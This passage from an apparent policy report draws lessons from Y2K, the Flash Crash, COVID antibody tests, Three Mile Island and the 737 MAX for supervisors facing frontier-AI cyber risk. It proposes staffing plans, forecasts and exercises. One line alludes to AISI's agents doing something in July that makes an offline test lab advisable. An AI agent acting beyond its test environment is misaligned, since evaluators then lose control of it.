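The Year 2000 bug is the most encouraging case for a supervisor with few specialists, but it was unusually easy to plan for. Everyone knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures, and it did not change while examiners were learning about it. The agencies had three and a half years between their first warning and the deadline, and nobody was trying to make the failures worse, as a criminal with a frontier model would.

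### The Flash Crash: explaining one afternoon in five months

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 700 points and quickly recovered. About $1 trillion of share value briefly disappeared. The SEC, which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had to find out why.

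Regulators lacked the data they needed to explain a crash. The public record of share trading, called the consolidated tape, leaves out most trades of fewer than 100 shares, according to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024). It also shows only the highest price buyers are offering and the lowest price sellers will accept. Investigators also need to see the orders waiting at worse prices, because prices collapse when those orders run out or traders cancel them. The exchanges had this information, but regulators had no ready way to combine and analyse it.

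The CFTC and SEC (2010) published preliminary findings after twelve days, in which they called reconstructing even a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking", with hundreds of millions of data points. According to an account quoted in FinTech Futures' *Market surveillance*, investigators first wanted to know whether the trouble had started in shares or futures. To find out, they had to rebuild the order books for thousands of shares, which took nearly four months.

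The main report is dated 30 September 2010, 147 days after the crash. It found that a mutual fund company's automated sale of about $4.1 billion in futures had helped set off the fall. The program had adjusted its selling to trading volume without regard to price. This explanation was incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London whom the report had not identified, with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

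The SEC acted before it had a full explanation of the crash. On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, it approved a trial of circuit breakers that would pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. This was a sensible first step because a short pause is useful whatever the cause of a sudden fall, and regulators can reverse the rule if it does harm.

Better tools took much longer. The SEC's Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS) came into use in early 2013, about 32 months after the crash. It collects around a billion records a day from 13 exchanges, timed to the microsecond. FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system* reported that the SEC based it on software from Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading company, and that it went live less than six months after the SEC announced the plan. Most of the 32 months therefore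 passed before the SEC had settled on a system it could buy and adapt.

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC also proposed a more ambitious database, the consolidated audit trail, which would show who had placed each order. Progress was "glacial", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC renews push for stock-tracking system to find causes of market disruptions*. Brokers began sending data to the database only in 2020.

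Adam Sussman, an analyst quoted in The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, was not sure that the database was worth $4 billion. He saw no evidence that it would have let the SEC limit the damage on the day, though it might have shortened the investigation from five months to a few weeks. He was probably right about the day of the crash. But for those five months, regulators couldn't tell whether the same thing might happen again the next morning, and a much cheaper system like MIDAS could have reduced that uncertainty.

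Expertise also depended on a few people. Gregg Berman joined the SEC in 2009, led much of the analysis of the crash, and helped create the office that ran MIDAS. He later left (Lynch, *SEC top equity market structure expert to depart this month*, Reuters), but the SEC kept the office and the system.

The comparison with AI has two important limits. The SEC and CFTC could require exchanges and brokers to hand over records, but a bank supervisor cannot demand them from the developer of a model that a criminal used. The two agencies were also studying a single past event, so the evidence did not change while they worked.

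### Antibody tests: borrowing a laboratory

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers wanted antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection in the blood. Nobody yet knew how much antibodies protected people, but politicians described the tests as a way to reopen the economy. The FDA's reviewers were busy with more urgent tests for current infection.

On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests without its review if they checked the tests themselves, notified the FDA and included certain warnings. Shah and Shuren explain in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the agency meant the tests to be used mainly by specialist laboratories, which could judge a test's quality themselves.

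By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale under this policy, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), the health department's internal watchdog. Many performed badly, and some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. The city of Laredo in Texas spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they could diagnose current infections. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) reports that the manufacturer had advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that 97% of uninfected people would correctly test negative, but the real figure was close to 20%.

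The FDA had no laboratory of its own ready to check the claims, so it turned to the National Cancer Institute (NCI). NCI already had an advanced antibody laboratory for its work on vaccines against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer, and redirected part of that laboratory to COVID-19. Its first published evaluations date from 21 April, 36 days after the FDA opened the market. An FDA official told the Inspector General that, as far as the agency knew, the US government had never tested such products itself to make regulatory decisions.

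The NCI's standard test was small and simple. The laboratory tried each product on 30 blood samples that contained antibodies and 80 that did not. The FDA published the results product by product, including these three:

| Product | Date of evaluation | Sensitivity | Specificity | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chembio DPP | 21 April 2020 | 82.1% | 81.2% | FDA withdrew its authorisation |
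| Cellex qSARS-CoV-2 | 8 May 2020 | 76.7% | 100% | Company withdrew it |
| Euroimmun IgG | 21 April 2020 | 90.0% | 100% | Stayed authorised |

Cellex's antibody test had been the first to receive emergency authorisation from the FDA, on 1 April, and Chembio's had also received it. Independent testing therefore found weaknesses in tests that had passed the FDA's review as well as in those that had skipped it.

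A specificity of 81% may sound respectable, but when few people have had the disease, it makes a positive result almost worthless. The chance that a person with a positive result really has antibodies is

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of people tested who have antibodies. If that share is 5%, the chance is only about 19% for Chembio's product, so more than four in five positive results would be wrong. For Cellex's product, the same formula gives 100%, because it produced no false positives on the 80 negative samples. Its weakness was that it missed almost a quarter of the people with antibodies.

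On 4 May, seven weeks after its original policy, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days. It also required overall sensitivity of at least 90% and overall specificity of at least 95%. If 5% of people had antibodies, about half of the positive results from a test that only just met both minimums would be wrong. The thresholds removed the worst products, but doctors still had to understand what a positive result meant.

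Eighty negative samples were enough to reject Chembio's product with confidence, because the 95% range for its specificity, 71% to 88%, was entirely below the new minimum. The FDA did not withdraw the product's authorisation until 16 June, eight weeks after the evaluation. The delay may have had good legal or scientific reasons, but it shows that a regulator can be slow to act even when testing is fast.

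By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests evaluated by the NCI lacked adequate performance data. It had also removed 225 tests from its public list, according to Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), which excerpts an article by two FDA officials. The officials called the March policy "flawed" and recommended that the government set up independent testing before the next outbreak.

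GAO found that the FDA's looser rules helped make more COVID-19 tests available early in the pandemic, and a shortage of tests for current infection could also have led to deaths. But the argument for speed was weaker for antibody tests because few patients needed one urgently.

Some supervisors have a head start that the FDA lacked, because AI safety institutes already have laboratories. But testing a general-purpose model is harder than testing an antibody kit. The NCI knew which of its 110 blood samples contained antibodies, so it could mark each answer right or wrong, and a kit works the same way each time. Nobody has a similar set of test cases that would show whether a general-purpose model is safe for every use in a hospital.

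### Three Mile Island: inspectors on site and an industry institute

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They overestimated how much water the reactor contained and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

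Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency cooling too soon. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. One of its engineers urged the company to send plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so before the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny reconstructed this history in its report of October 1979.

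The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also confused during the emergency. Two days after the accident, its headquarters recommended an evacuation when it heard of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirem an hour. Officials thought the reading came from outside the plant, where people lived, but a helicopter crew had taken it directly above one of the plant's vents. Supervisors can misread an AI evaluation in the same way if they know the score but not the test conditions.

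The NRC had started to station resident inspectors at nuclear plants before the Three Mile Island accident, but that plant did not have one. Afterwards the NRC expanded the scheme so that at least two inspectors would normally work full-time at each site. They can enter the control room, watch repairs and read the plant's records every day. The NRC pays them and limits how long they can stay at one plant, so that they don't become too close to its managers.

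The NRC also set up a technical training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, where inspectors learn how reactors work and practise on replicas of control rooms. This training complemented their daily experience. An inspector who has practised dealing with a stuck valve on a simulator is more likely to notice when an instrument at a real plant is misleading.

The industry created its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, about eight months after the accident. INPO inspects plants with teams that include engineers on loan from other companies. It trains staff and circulates reports of faults, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches every operator. Its detailed assessments are confidential, which makes operators more willing to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking INPO's work.

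The title of *Hostages of Each Other*, political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, describes why companies cooperated. Another serious accident anywhere could have led the public to reject nuclear power everywhere. INPO also told chief executives how their plants compared with others, which put pressure on the weakest.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO, the industry body, had the expertise to recognise poor management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and repeatedly warned the company that ran it, but the problems continued. The plant stopped only in March 1987, when the NRC used its legal power as regulator to order a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then helped to press for new leadership.

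American reactors became much more reliable over the following decades, and none has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. The reforms probably contributed, as did better equipment and the sale of some plants to more experienced operators.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many uses, is hard to detect and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz argues that the comparison can still help, partly because the differences show which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

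The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may be hard to copy. When the industry founded it, most American electricity companies had local monopolies and lost little by sharing their experience. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more reason to hide their mistakes from one another. Resident inspectors may be easier to copy. A bank supervisor probably can't station anyone at an AI company, but it can place an examiner in a large bank to watch how staff find and repair flaws.

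### The Boeing 737 MAX: relying on the company's engineers

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered an automatic flight-control system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the Boeing 737 MAX was safe before airlines could fly it. Like earlier airliners, the MAX was too complex for the FAA's own engineers to check every part. US law therefore lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who approve designs on the FAA's behalf but stay on the company's payroll. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked under this arrangement, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

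Delegation gives a regulator immediate access to the people who know a product best. Regulators had used it in approving many safe airliners, so the two crashes do not show that it always fails. But the regulator must still learn about important changes, which did not happen with MCAS.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended the system to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far each time it activated. MCAS used only one of the two relevant sensors at a time, so a single fault could set it off.

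Investigators found that some FAA engineers who had studied the earlier version of MCAS never received a full account of the more powerful one. The FAA group that set pilot training believed MCAS acted only in rare conditions, and agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. As a result, most pilots did not know the system existed.

Boeing had another warning in 2012, when a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged that the delay could have been catastrophic. A US House of Representatives investigation found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result, but it found no evidence that they had told the agency.

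After the first crash, the FAA acted quickly but not strongly enough. Within nine days it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, though the order did not name MCAS. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when many foreign regulators had already done so. It allowed them to fly again 20 months later.

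In October 2019, a review by aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf.

The FAA needed enough expertise to question what Boeing's engineers told it, for example by asking what had changed since its last review and what would happen if the sensor failed. The embedded evaluators at AI companies are more independent than Boeing's delegates were because they work for outside organisations, but they too can miss a change that nobody shows them.

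The FAA had much stronger powers than most supervisors have over AI. It could demand any test result and refuse to let the aircraft fly. An airliner's approved design also stays the same unless the manufacturer seeks approval for a change, while an AI developer can often replace a model overnight.

### What recurred

| Case | Main gap at the start | How the regulator gained expertise | Time taken | Result |
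|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | Few technical examiners for 22,000 institutions | Trained generalists and set a timetable | 33 months from first warning to the end of the FDIC's second round | Minor faults only, cause disputed |
| Flash Crash | No usable record of all orders | Rebuilt the data by hand, then adapted a trading company's software | 5 months to explain it, 32 to a working system | Much better data, incomplete explanation |
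| Antibody tests | No independent test results | Borrowed a cancer laboratory | 36 days to the first evaluations | Many poor products removed, but after people had used them |
| Three Mile Island | Warnings did not spread and inspectors were seldom on site | Resident inspectors, training and an industry institute | 8 months to found the institute, years for the rest | Better performance, with several causes |
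| 737 MAX | Too few FAA engineers to check everything | Delegated work to Boeing employees | Delegation already in place, 20 months of grounding to correct the design | Two crashes, then tighter rules |

The quickest solutions used existing facilities or software. The NCI had an antibody laboratory and Tradeworx had trading software, so both could help within months of a decision. The consolidated audit trail, which the SEC and the industry had to build from scratch, took a decade. A supervisor facing a capability shock should therefore find out who already has a suitable laboratory or dataset before designing its own.

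In several cases, somebody outside the regulator already had the crucial information. The exchanges had the missing orders, Babcock & Wilcox had an engineer's warning, and Boeing knew how MCAS had changed. Similarly, the FDA assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were using the first government test for current COVID-19 infection, then learned in February 2020 that only seven were. The HHS Office of Inspector General attributes the mistake partly to the FDA's habit of talking to test developers but not to the laboratories that used their products. A financial regulator would do the same with AI if it talked to a developer such as Anthropic but not to the engineers at a bank that uses its models.

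Regulators also made important mistakes at first. The FDIC had to repeat inspections because its questions were inadequate, and the FDA reversed its policy on antibody tests within seven weeks. Both mistakes were fixable because GAO, in the first case, and the NCI, in the second, checked the work early. Nobody outside Boeing checked MCAS as effectively before the first crash.

The cases give conflicting evidence on whether regulators should work closely with companies. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and Boeing's delegated engineers both worked every day inside the organisations they were judging. But the inspectors worked for the NRC, which could move them to another plant, while the delegates depended on Boeing for their careers. Daily contact seems most useful when the regulator employs the people doing the judging, though these two cases differ in too many other ways to prove it.

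General training also worked much better in some cases than in others. Ordinary examiners could check a bank's progress on year 2000 repairs because specialists had already broken the task into steps, but they could not have worked out which order triggered the Flash Crash. Supervising frontier AI will require both step-by-step checks and specialist investigation.

These five cases cannot establish how often any of the methods succeeds, because they are few and were not chosen at random. Even if a random sample of five had all been clear successes, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. All five cases here are American, and four became famous because something had gone wrong. When a supervisor handles a new technology quietly and well, an inquiry seldom follows to record how it did so.

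### What is new about AI

The largest difference is speed. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would double in roughly the time the SEC and CFTC took to explain the Flash Crash. It would grow about 19-fold during the grounding of the 737 MAX, and more than 100-fold in the 32 months between the Flash Crash and MIDAS. The trend might not last that long, but even a much slower one would outdate the original questions.

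In the earlier cases, knowledge stayed useful much longer than it does with frontier AI. A nuclear inspector can use what she knows about a reactor for decades, because the reactor may run for more than 40 years. A specialist who learned in April 2026 how Mythos Preview behaved had to learn about several newer models before the end of the year.

AI also affects many industries at once, so their regulators may all need the same few specialists. The NRC did not have to compete with bank supervisors for reactor experts after Three Mile Island, and the FDA could borrow part of a cancer laboratory because the NCI could spare it.

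Most of the earlier dangers also came from companies or products that the regulator could control. The FAA could ground an aircraft, and the FDA could stop a company from selling a bad test. A bank supervisor can't recall an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded. Unlike a reactor valve or a two-digit date, attackers can also change their methods in response to what the banks do.

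But AI could also speed up some of this learning. The Flash Crash investigators spent nearly four months rebuilding order books, and FDIC examiners had to compare answers from thousands of banks. Current models can write software to organise such data and can search long documents for inconsistencies. A supervisor could use one to search banks' security plans for any that give no date for fixing a known flaw, then have an examiner check the results against the original plans.

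## A first-year plan and ways to test whether it works

The developer usually knows most about a new model, and an AI safety institute can check some of the developer's claims. But only the supervisor can decide what a bank, hospital or power company must do. The lead times below are estimates, and the shortest apply only if the supervisor signed the necessary agreements before the shock.

| Route | Time to first useful advice | Independence | Sector knowledge | Cost | What remains after a year |
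|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff, through secondments, training and hiring | 3 to 8 weeks for a borrowed academic, 6 to 9 months for a normal hire | High for permanent staff, lower for people on loan from industry | High among examiners, low among most AI specialists | About £200,000 a year per specialist, plus examiners' time | Trained examiners, and any hires who stay |
| AI safety institute as a shared service | A day for a phone call, 4 to 6 weeks for a test on an existing range | Fairly high, but institutes need developers' consent to test unreleased models | Low until the supervisor supplies it | A share of the institute's staff, plus someone to question its work | Test files and a working relationship |
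| Developer liaison | Hours or days | Low | Low | Little money, but staff time to check claims | Contacts and written terms, which the company may be able to end |

Developer liaison is the fastest and cheapest route but the least independent, so a supervisor should use it mainly to get early facts. The supervisor should spend most of the money on its own staff, who have to question what the other two routes provide.

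### Four stages, each with an owner and a written product

Clancy (2026) reported on 3 December, in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, that European authorities faced calls for "quick and dirty" answers to the threat. A rough answer is useful if the supervisor records how uncertain it is and when someone will revise it. Each stage of the plan therefore ends with a document for which one named person is responsible.

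| Stage | Owner | Written product | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Head of cyber or resilience supervision | Two-page note on what is claimed, who has checked it and what firms should do now | Which firms to call, and whether to send a warning |
| 30 days | The same person, with a lawyer | A short set of questions to every major firm, and signed agreements for secondees and testing | Which firms and shared suppliers need attention first |
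| 90 days | Head of supervision | A written judgment on each of the most exposed firms | Repair deadlines, inspections and orders |
| 12 months | The supervisor's board, with internal audit | A review of test results and of decisions that technical advice changed | Which posts and agreements to make permanent |

The owner can write the first note after calling the developer, the safety institute, the national cyber agency and the security chief of at least one firm. On 10 April 2026, three days after the Mythos announcement, the owner could have written that Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws and that no independent tester had published results. The owner could still have advised banks to fix known critical flaws first, and would have revised the note on 13 April, when AISI's first results came out.

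Supervisors in other sectors should get a copy the same day. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that finance depends on sectors such as energy and telecoms, so an attack that shuts down a power company may also force the banks it supplies to stop work.

Many supervisors will have to collect basic facts by day 30. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covered 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and authorities in 151 jurisdictions. Only 24% of the authorities collected data on how firms used AI, according to Global News (2026). The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that 69% of all respondents relied on OpenAI. The survey ended in January 2026, before the Mythos announcement, but this dependence is a good reason for supervisors to ask each firm which AI companies it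 relies on. The answers would show how many firms could lose the same service at once.

The supervisor also needs to choose which examiners will work on AI and decide which of their other tasks can wait. It should check the defences of its own computers too, as the Bank of England did.

By day 90 the supervisor should be judging firms' answers. For each of the most exposed firms, the head of supervision signs a short document that sets a repair deadline, gives the evidence for it and lists what new facts would change the deadline. In 2026 the ECB first demanded action plans on day 91. A supervisor that had sent its questions by day 30 could be inspecting the weakest firms by then.

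The 12-month review should not come from the team that did the work. Internal audit can run it, or another regulator can.

Health authorities would first have to agree which of them will take the lead, since several bodies share responsibility for a single infusion pump. An energy regulator would need a plant engineer by the 90-day stage to judge which repairs can safely wait for a planned shutdown.

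### Small regulators

A regulator with thirty employees can't spare several examiners. It could assign one official to frontier AI for half of each week, adopt a larger regulator's questions, and share a secondee with two or three similar bodies.

American bank regulators already share and shorten technical procedures. The FDIC examines banks' computer systems under a programme called InTREx, which state agencies can also use. A 2023 audit by the FDIC's inspector general, *Implementation of the FDIC's Information Technology Risk Examination (InTREx) Program*, cites a survey in which 14 of 40 state agencies used a shortened version or a mixture of the short and full versions. The Federal Reserve uses fewer than half of the procedures for simpler banks. Shortening the list is sensible, but someone with technical knowledge has to decide which procedures to drop.

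A small regulator can also get research help from outside. The Dubai Financial Services Authority produced *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative, which is part of an international non-profit. The paper covers the speed of attacks, shared suppliers, control of AI agents, and recovery. It does not set policy or create requirements, so the regulator still has to decide what its firms must do.

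### Countries without an AI safety institute

Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, nine had no body for evaluating AI. Supervisors in those nine can ask their national cyber agency or a university to interpret AISI's published tests. They should also try to arrange for someone at a foreign institute to explain by phone, when needed, how the testers got a score.

In poorer countries the shortages may be more basic. At the launch of the Cambridge survey, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said that authorities in emerging markets often lack the data and skills to adopt AI, The Star reported. A supervisor without them could leave model testing to others for the first year. It would gain more from a list of the software its banks run and from watching each bank restore its records from a backup. Neighbouring countries whose banks use the same software supplier could share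 one specialist to examine it.

### Supervisors refused access to a model

Bailey said some restriction on access to frontier models is an important part of managing the risks, so refusals of access will probably continue even if developers and supervisors cooperate well.

A supervisor without access to the restricted model can still write the 72-hour note, question firms and run exercises. It can test an open-weight model instead, allowing for the fact that the best closed models are more capable. If one of its banks has the restricted model, examiners can ask what the bank found using it. Every document should state that nobody at the supervisor has used the restricted model. Otherwise, readers may take the lack of alarming test results as a sign that the model is safe.

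### Eight hires or a mixed team

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two staffing plans. Under Plan A, it hires eight specialists to start at the beginning of month 7. Under Plan B, it borrows two secondees from month 3, has four of its supervisors spend half their time on AI work from month 2, and hires two specialists from month 7. A person-month is one person working full-time for a month.

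| Who | Person-months by end of month 6 | Person-months by end of month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: eight hires | 0 | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| Plan B: two secondees | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Plan B: four supervisors at half time | 4 × ½ × 5 = 10 | 4 × ½ × 11 = 22 |
| Plan B: two hires | 0 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Plan B in total | 18 | 54 |

Plan B provides 18 person-months before Plan A provides any, and the first half-year may be when the supervisor needs them most. Anand and colleagues reported that in October 2026 a senior executive at a large European bank worried about major damage to banking and markets within six months. A supervisor that had adopted Plan A that month would have had no specialists working during those six months.

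The total of 54 person-months makes Plan B look better than it is, because 22 of them come from existing supervision and only 32 are new labour. Those 22 are equivalent to losing two full-time examiners for 11 months, and other inspections will suffer unless the supervisor drops some work. Counting only new labour, Plan A catches up with Plan B by the end of month 8.

Equal hours do not mean equal skill either. If an hour of a newly trained supervisor's time is worth a fraction w of a specialist's, Plan B provides

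32 + 22w

specialist-months by the end of the year. This exceeds Plan A's 48 only if w is more than about 0.73. If w is 0.5, Plan B provides 43 by month 12, but it also provides 13 by month 6, when Plan A has provided none. The value of w depends on the question. An experienced examiner may be worth more than an AI specialist when judging a bank's recovery plan, and far less when reading the records of a cyber test.

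Recruitment delays would hurt Plan A much more. If all the hires start three months late, Plan A falls to 24 person-months in the first year and Plan B to 48. Plan B's weak point is its reliance on secondees. If they leave after six months and nobody replaces them, its total falls to 46 person-months.

At £200,000 a year per specialist, Plan A costs £800,000 in the first year and £1.6 million in the second. If the supervisor pays for the secondees in full, Plan B's secondees and hires cost about £530,000 in the first year. Plan B is better during a shock, but Plan A builds a stronger permanent team. A supervisor could start with Plan B and decide at the 12-month review whether to hire more people.

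### Can officials spot a weak claim?

Person-months measure how much work officials put in, but not how good their judgment is. Regulators could test that with a blind review, in which officials assess developers' claims without knowing which company made them or what their colleagues think.

An outside specialist could prepare ten short test reports, five of them sound and five with a serious flaw. In one flawed report, the developer might test a model on a network without defenders and conclude that it could break into any bank. In another, the developer might stop the model too early and conclude that it is harmless. Officials mark each report as sound or flawed and explain why. The sound reports are included because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get full marks. Someone guessing at random would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

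The supervisor should have a second official review real work in the same way. The FDIC OIG audit found that examiners had left procedures incomplete and that the agency had no process for reviewing their technical papers before an examination ended. Some banks' ratings could therefore have been wrong without anyone noticing.

### Dated forecasts

Officials make predictions whenever they advise on AI, but they seldom give a probability and a date. They could write, for example, that there is a 70% chance that AISI will report by 30 June 2027 that an open-weight model has completed "The Last Ones". They could also forecast something the supervisor measures itself, such as whether large banks' median time to fix critical flaws will be under seven days by September.

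Once the answer is known, the supervisor can calculate a Brier score for each forecast:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower average is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. An official who always gives the likelier outcome an 80% chance, and is right 80% of the time, should average 0.16. The supervisor should not judge anyone on a handful of forecasts, because with only ten independent questions that official has about a one in eight chance of scoring worse than 0.25. With thirty, the chance falls to about one in forty.

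Research on forecasting suggests that generalists should take part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The two groups did about equally well overall on questions that were resolved by mid-2025.

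In an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). One group of superforecasters was furthest off. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A supervisor could therefore average several officials' forecasts and check whether they are usually too high or too low. If models keep improving faster than the supervisor forecasts, its repair deadlines are probably too long as well.

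*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends questions that resolve within six to 24 months. A supervisor should mostly choose the shorter ones, because long-term questions give feedback too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 contest had known outcomes about three years later.

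### Repeating a small evaluation

A team of officials could repeat a small part of one published result and try to explain any difference between their findings and the original. The team should work in a partner's secure laboratory with no internet connection, given what AISI's agents did in July.

Thirty attempts at a full simulated attack could cost as little as $1,500 to $3,000 in computing, at the lowest BIS estimate for a cheap model, though the engineers' time would cost more.

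Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 60% of a set of tasks, but the officials' test produces 12 successes in 30 attempts. If the true rate were 60%, a result that low would happen only about 2% of the time. The officials should first look for a difference in the conditions, such as a newer version of the model, a stricter safeguard or a tighter limit on computing power. To test the officials' skill, the partner could secretly change one of these settings and see whether they find the change.

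### A crisis exercise with a changed fact

In 2013, British financial authorities ran Waking Shark 2, a one-day exercise in which 220 people from 20 institutions responded to a simulated cyber attack. It revealed that the wider sector had no formal way to coordinate its communications, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*. Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019) reports that an exercise in November 2018 showed that the sector had carried out the recommendations from the previous exercise. This is encouraging evidence that organisations can learn from exercises, although the authorities were partly assessing their own work.

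An exercise can also change policy. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* explains that a 2022 test of disrupted payments led the Financial Policy Committee to update its impact tolerance, the limit it sets on disruption to payments. But large exercises take a long time. The Bank launched its current test in April 2026 and expects to publish findings in summer 2027. The scenario is a failure at a cloud company or other supplier. An AI attack could cause such a failure, but the exercise does not directly test officials' knowledge of AI.

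More relevant exercises are planned or under consideration. UK Finance notes that the Bank is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, two schemes in which testers imitate real attackers. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers approved exercises on frontier AI (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*), but they had not announced a date when EconoTimes published *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that emergency response and cross-border exercises lag behind other work on AI risk.

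A supervisor can run a smaller exercise in an afternoon, and should change an important fact halfway through. The officials might first learn that a restricted model can break into remote-access software that twelve banks use. They write their advice and send it to people playing the banks. An hour later, the organiser reveals that the successful test used a model that anyone can download. The threat is now much more urgent, and the officials have to decide whether the banks should cut off remote access that evening.

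The organiser records how long the officials take to change their advice, whether the correction reaches every bank that received the original, and whether anyone checks that the new fact is true. In some exercises the new fact should be false, because a team that accepts every correction has poor judgment too. Exercises could also simulate attacks on several firms at the same time, when officials can't give each bank their full attention. According to Bailey's letter, the Bank expects its own tests to put more weight on such attacks.

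Public accounts of past exercises describe how well organisations communicated and recovered, but there appears to be little evidence on how well officials judged technical claims. Supervisors could help fill this gap by publishing their results without naming banks.

### Signs that the plan is failing

A supervisor can look for most of these failures every three months by reading its own files.

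| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every briefing has one source | The same company or institute supplied the main fact in the last five briefings | Find a second source, or mark the fact as unchecked |
| No assessment ever changes a decision | Nobody can name a deadline, inspection or order that changed because of technical advice | Write down the planned decision before asking for the assessment |
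| Knowledge leaves with a secondee | The permanent colleague cannot repeat the main analysis | Set aside time for joint work before the secondee goes |
| Guidance outlives the model it describes | A document names an old model or has no review date | Review it every four or five months, and withdraw it if nobody does |

Some of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An assessment may usefully confirm that the original decision was right. If each assessment had a 10% chance of changing a decision, there would be about a 12% chance that 20 in a row changed nothing. For 50 in a row, the chance would be only 0.5%, so after 50 without a change the supervisor should ask whether its managers read the assessments or had already made up their minds.

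The inspector general's audit shows how easily guidance can become outdated. The FDIC introduced InTREx in 2016, based on a federal security framework from 2014. The government updated the framework in 2018, but in January 2023 three of the four main parts of InTREx still did not reflect current guidance. The procedures did not cover how banks managed the risk of attacks through their suppliers, although the SolarWinds attack in 2020 had compromised about 18,000 organisations this way.

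The FDIC also risked losing its technical knowledge. About 31% of its most advanced IT specialists could retire in 2022, and the share was due to reach 64% in 2027. Across the US government, the figures were 15% and 30%. A supervisor should check which of its permanent experts could leave soon, as well as when its secondees return to their employers.

The inspector general made 19 recommendations, and the FDIC fully agreed with 16 and partly with the others. It later updated the examination procedures, according to FDIC's *Information Technology Risk Examination (InTREx) Procedures*, and FDIC OIG has closed the recommendation to tell examiners about changes before they take effect. Closure means the FDIC dealt with the recommendation, but not necessarily that its examiners now judge banks better. The audit had also found that the FDIC had no goals or performance measures for the programme.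 A supervisor should give its officials a blind review in the first month, before much training, so that it can compare the score with the one at the end of the year.
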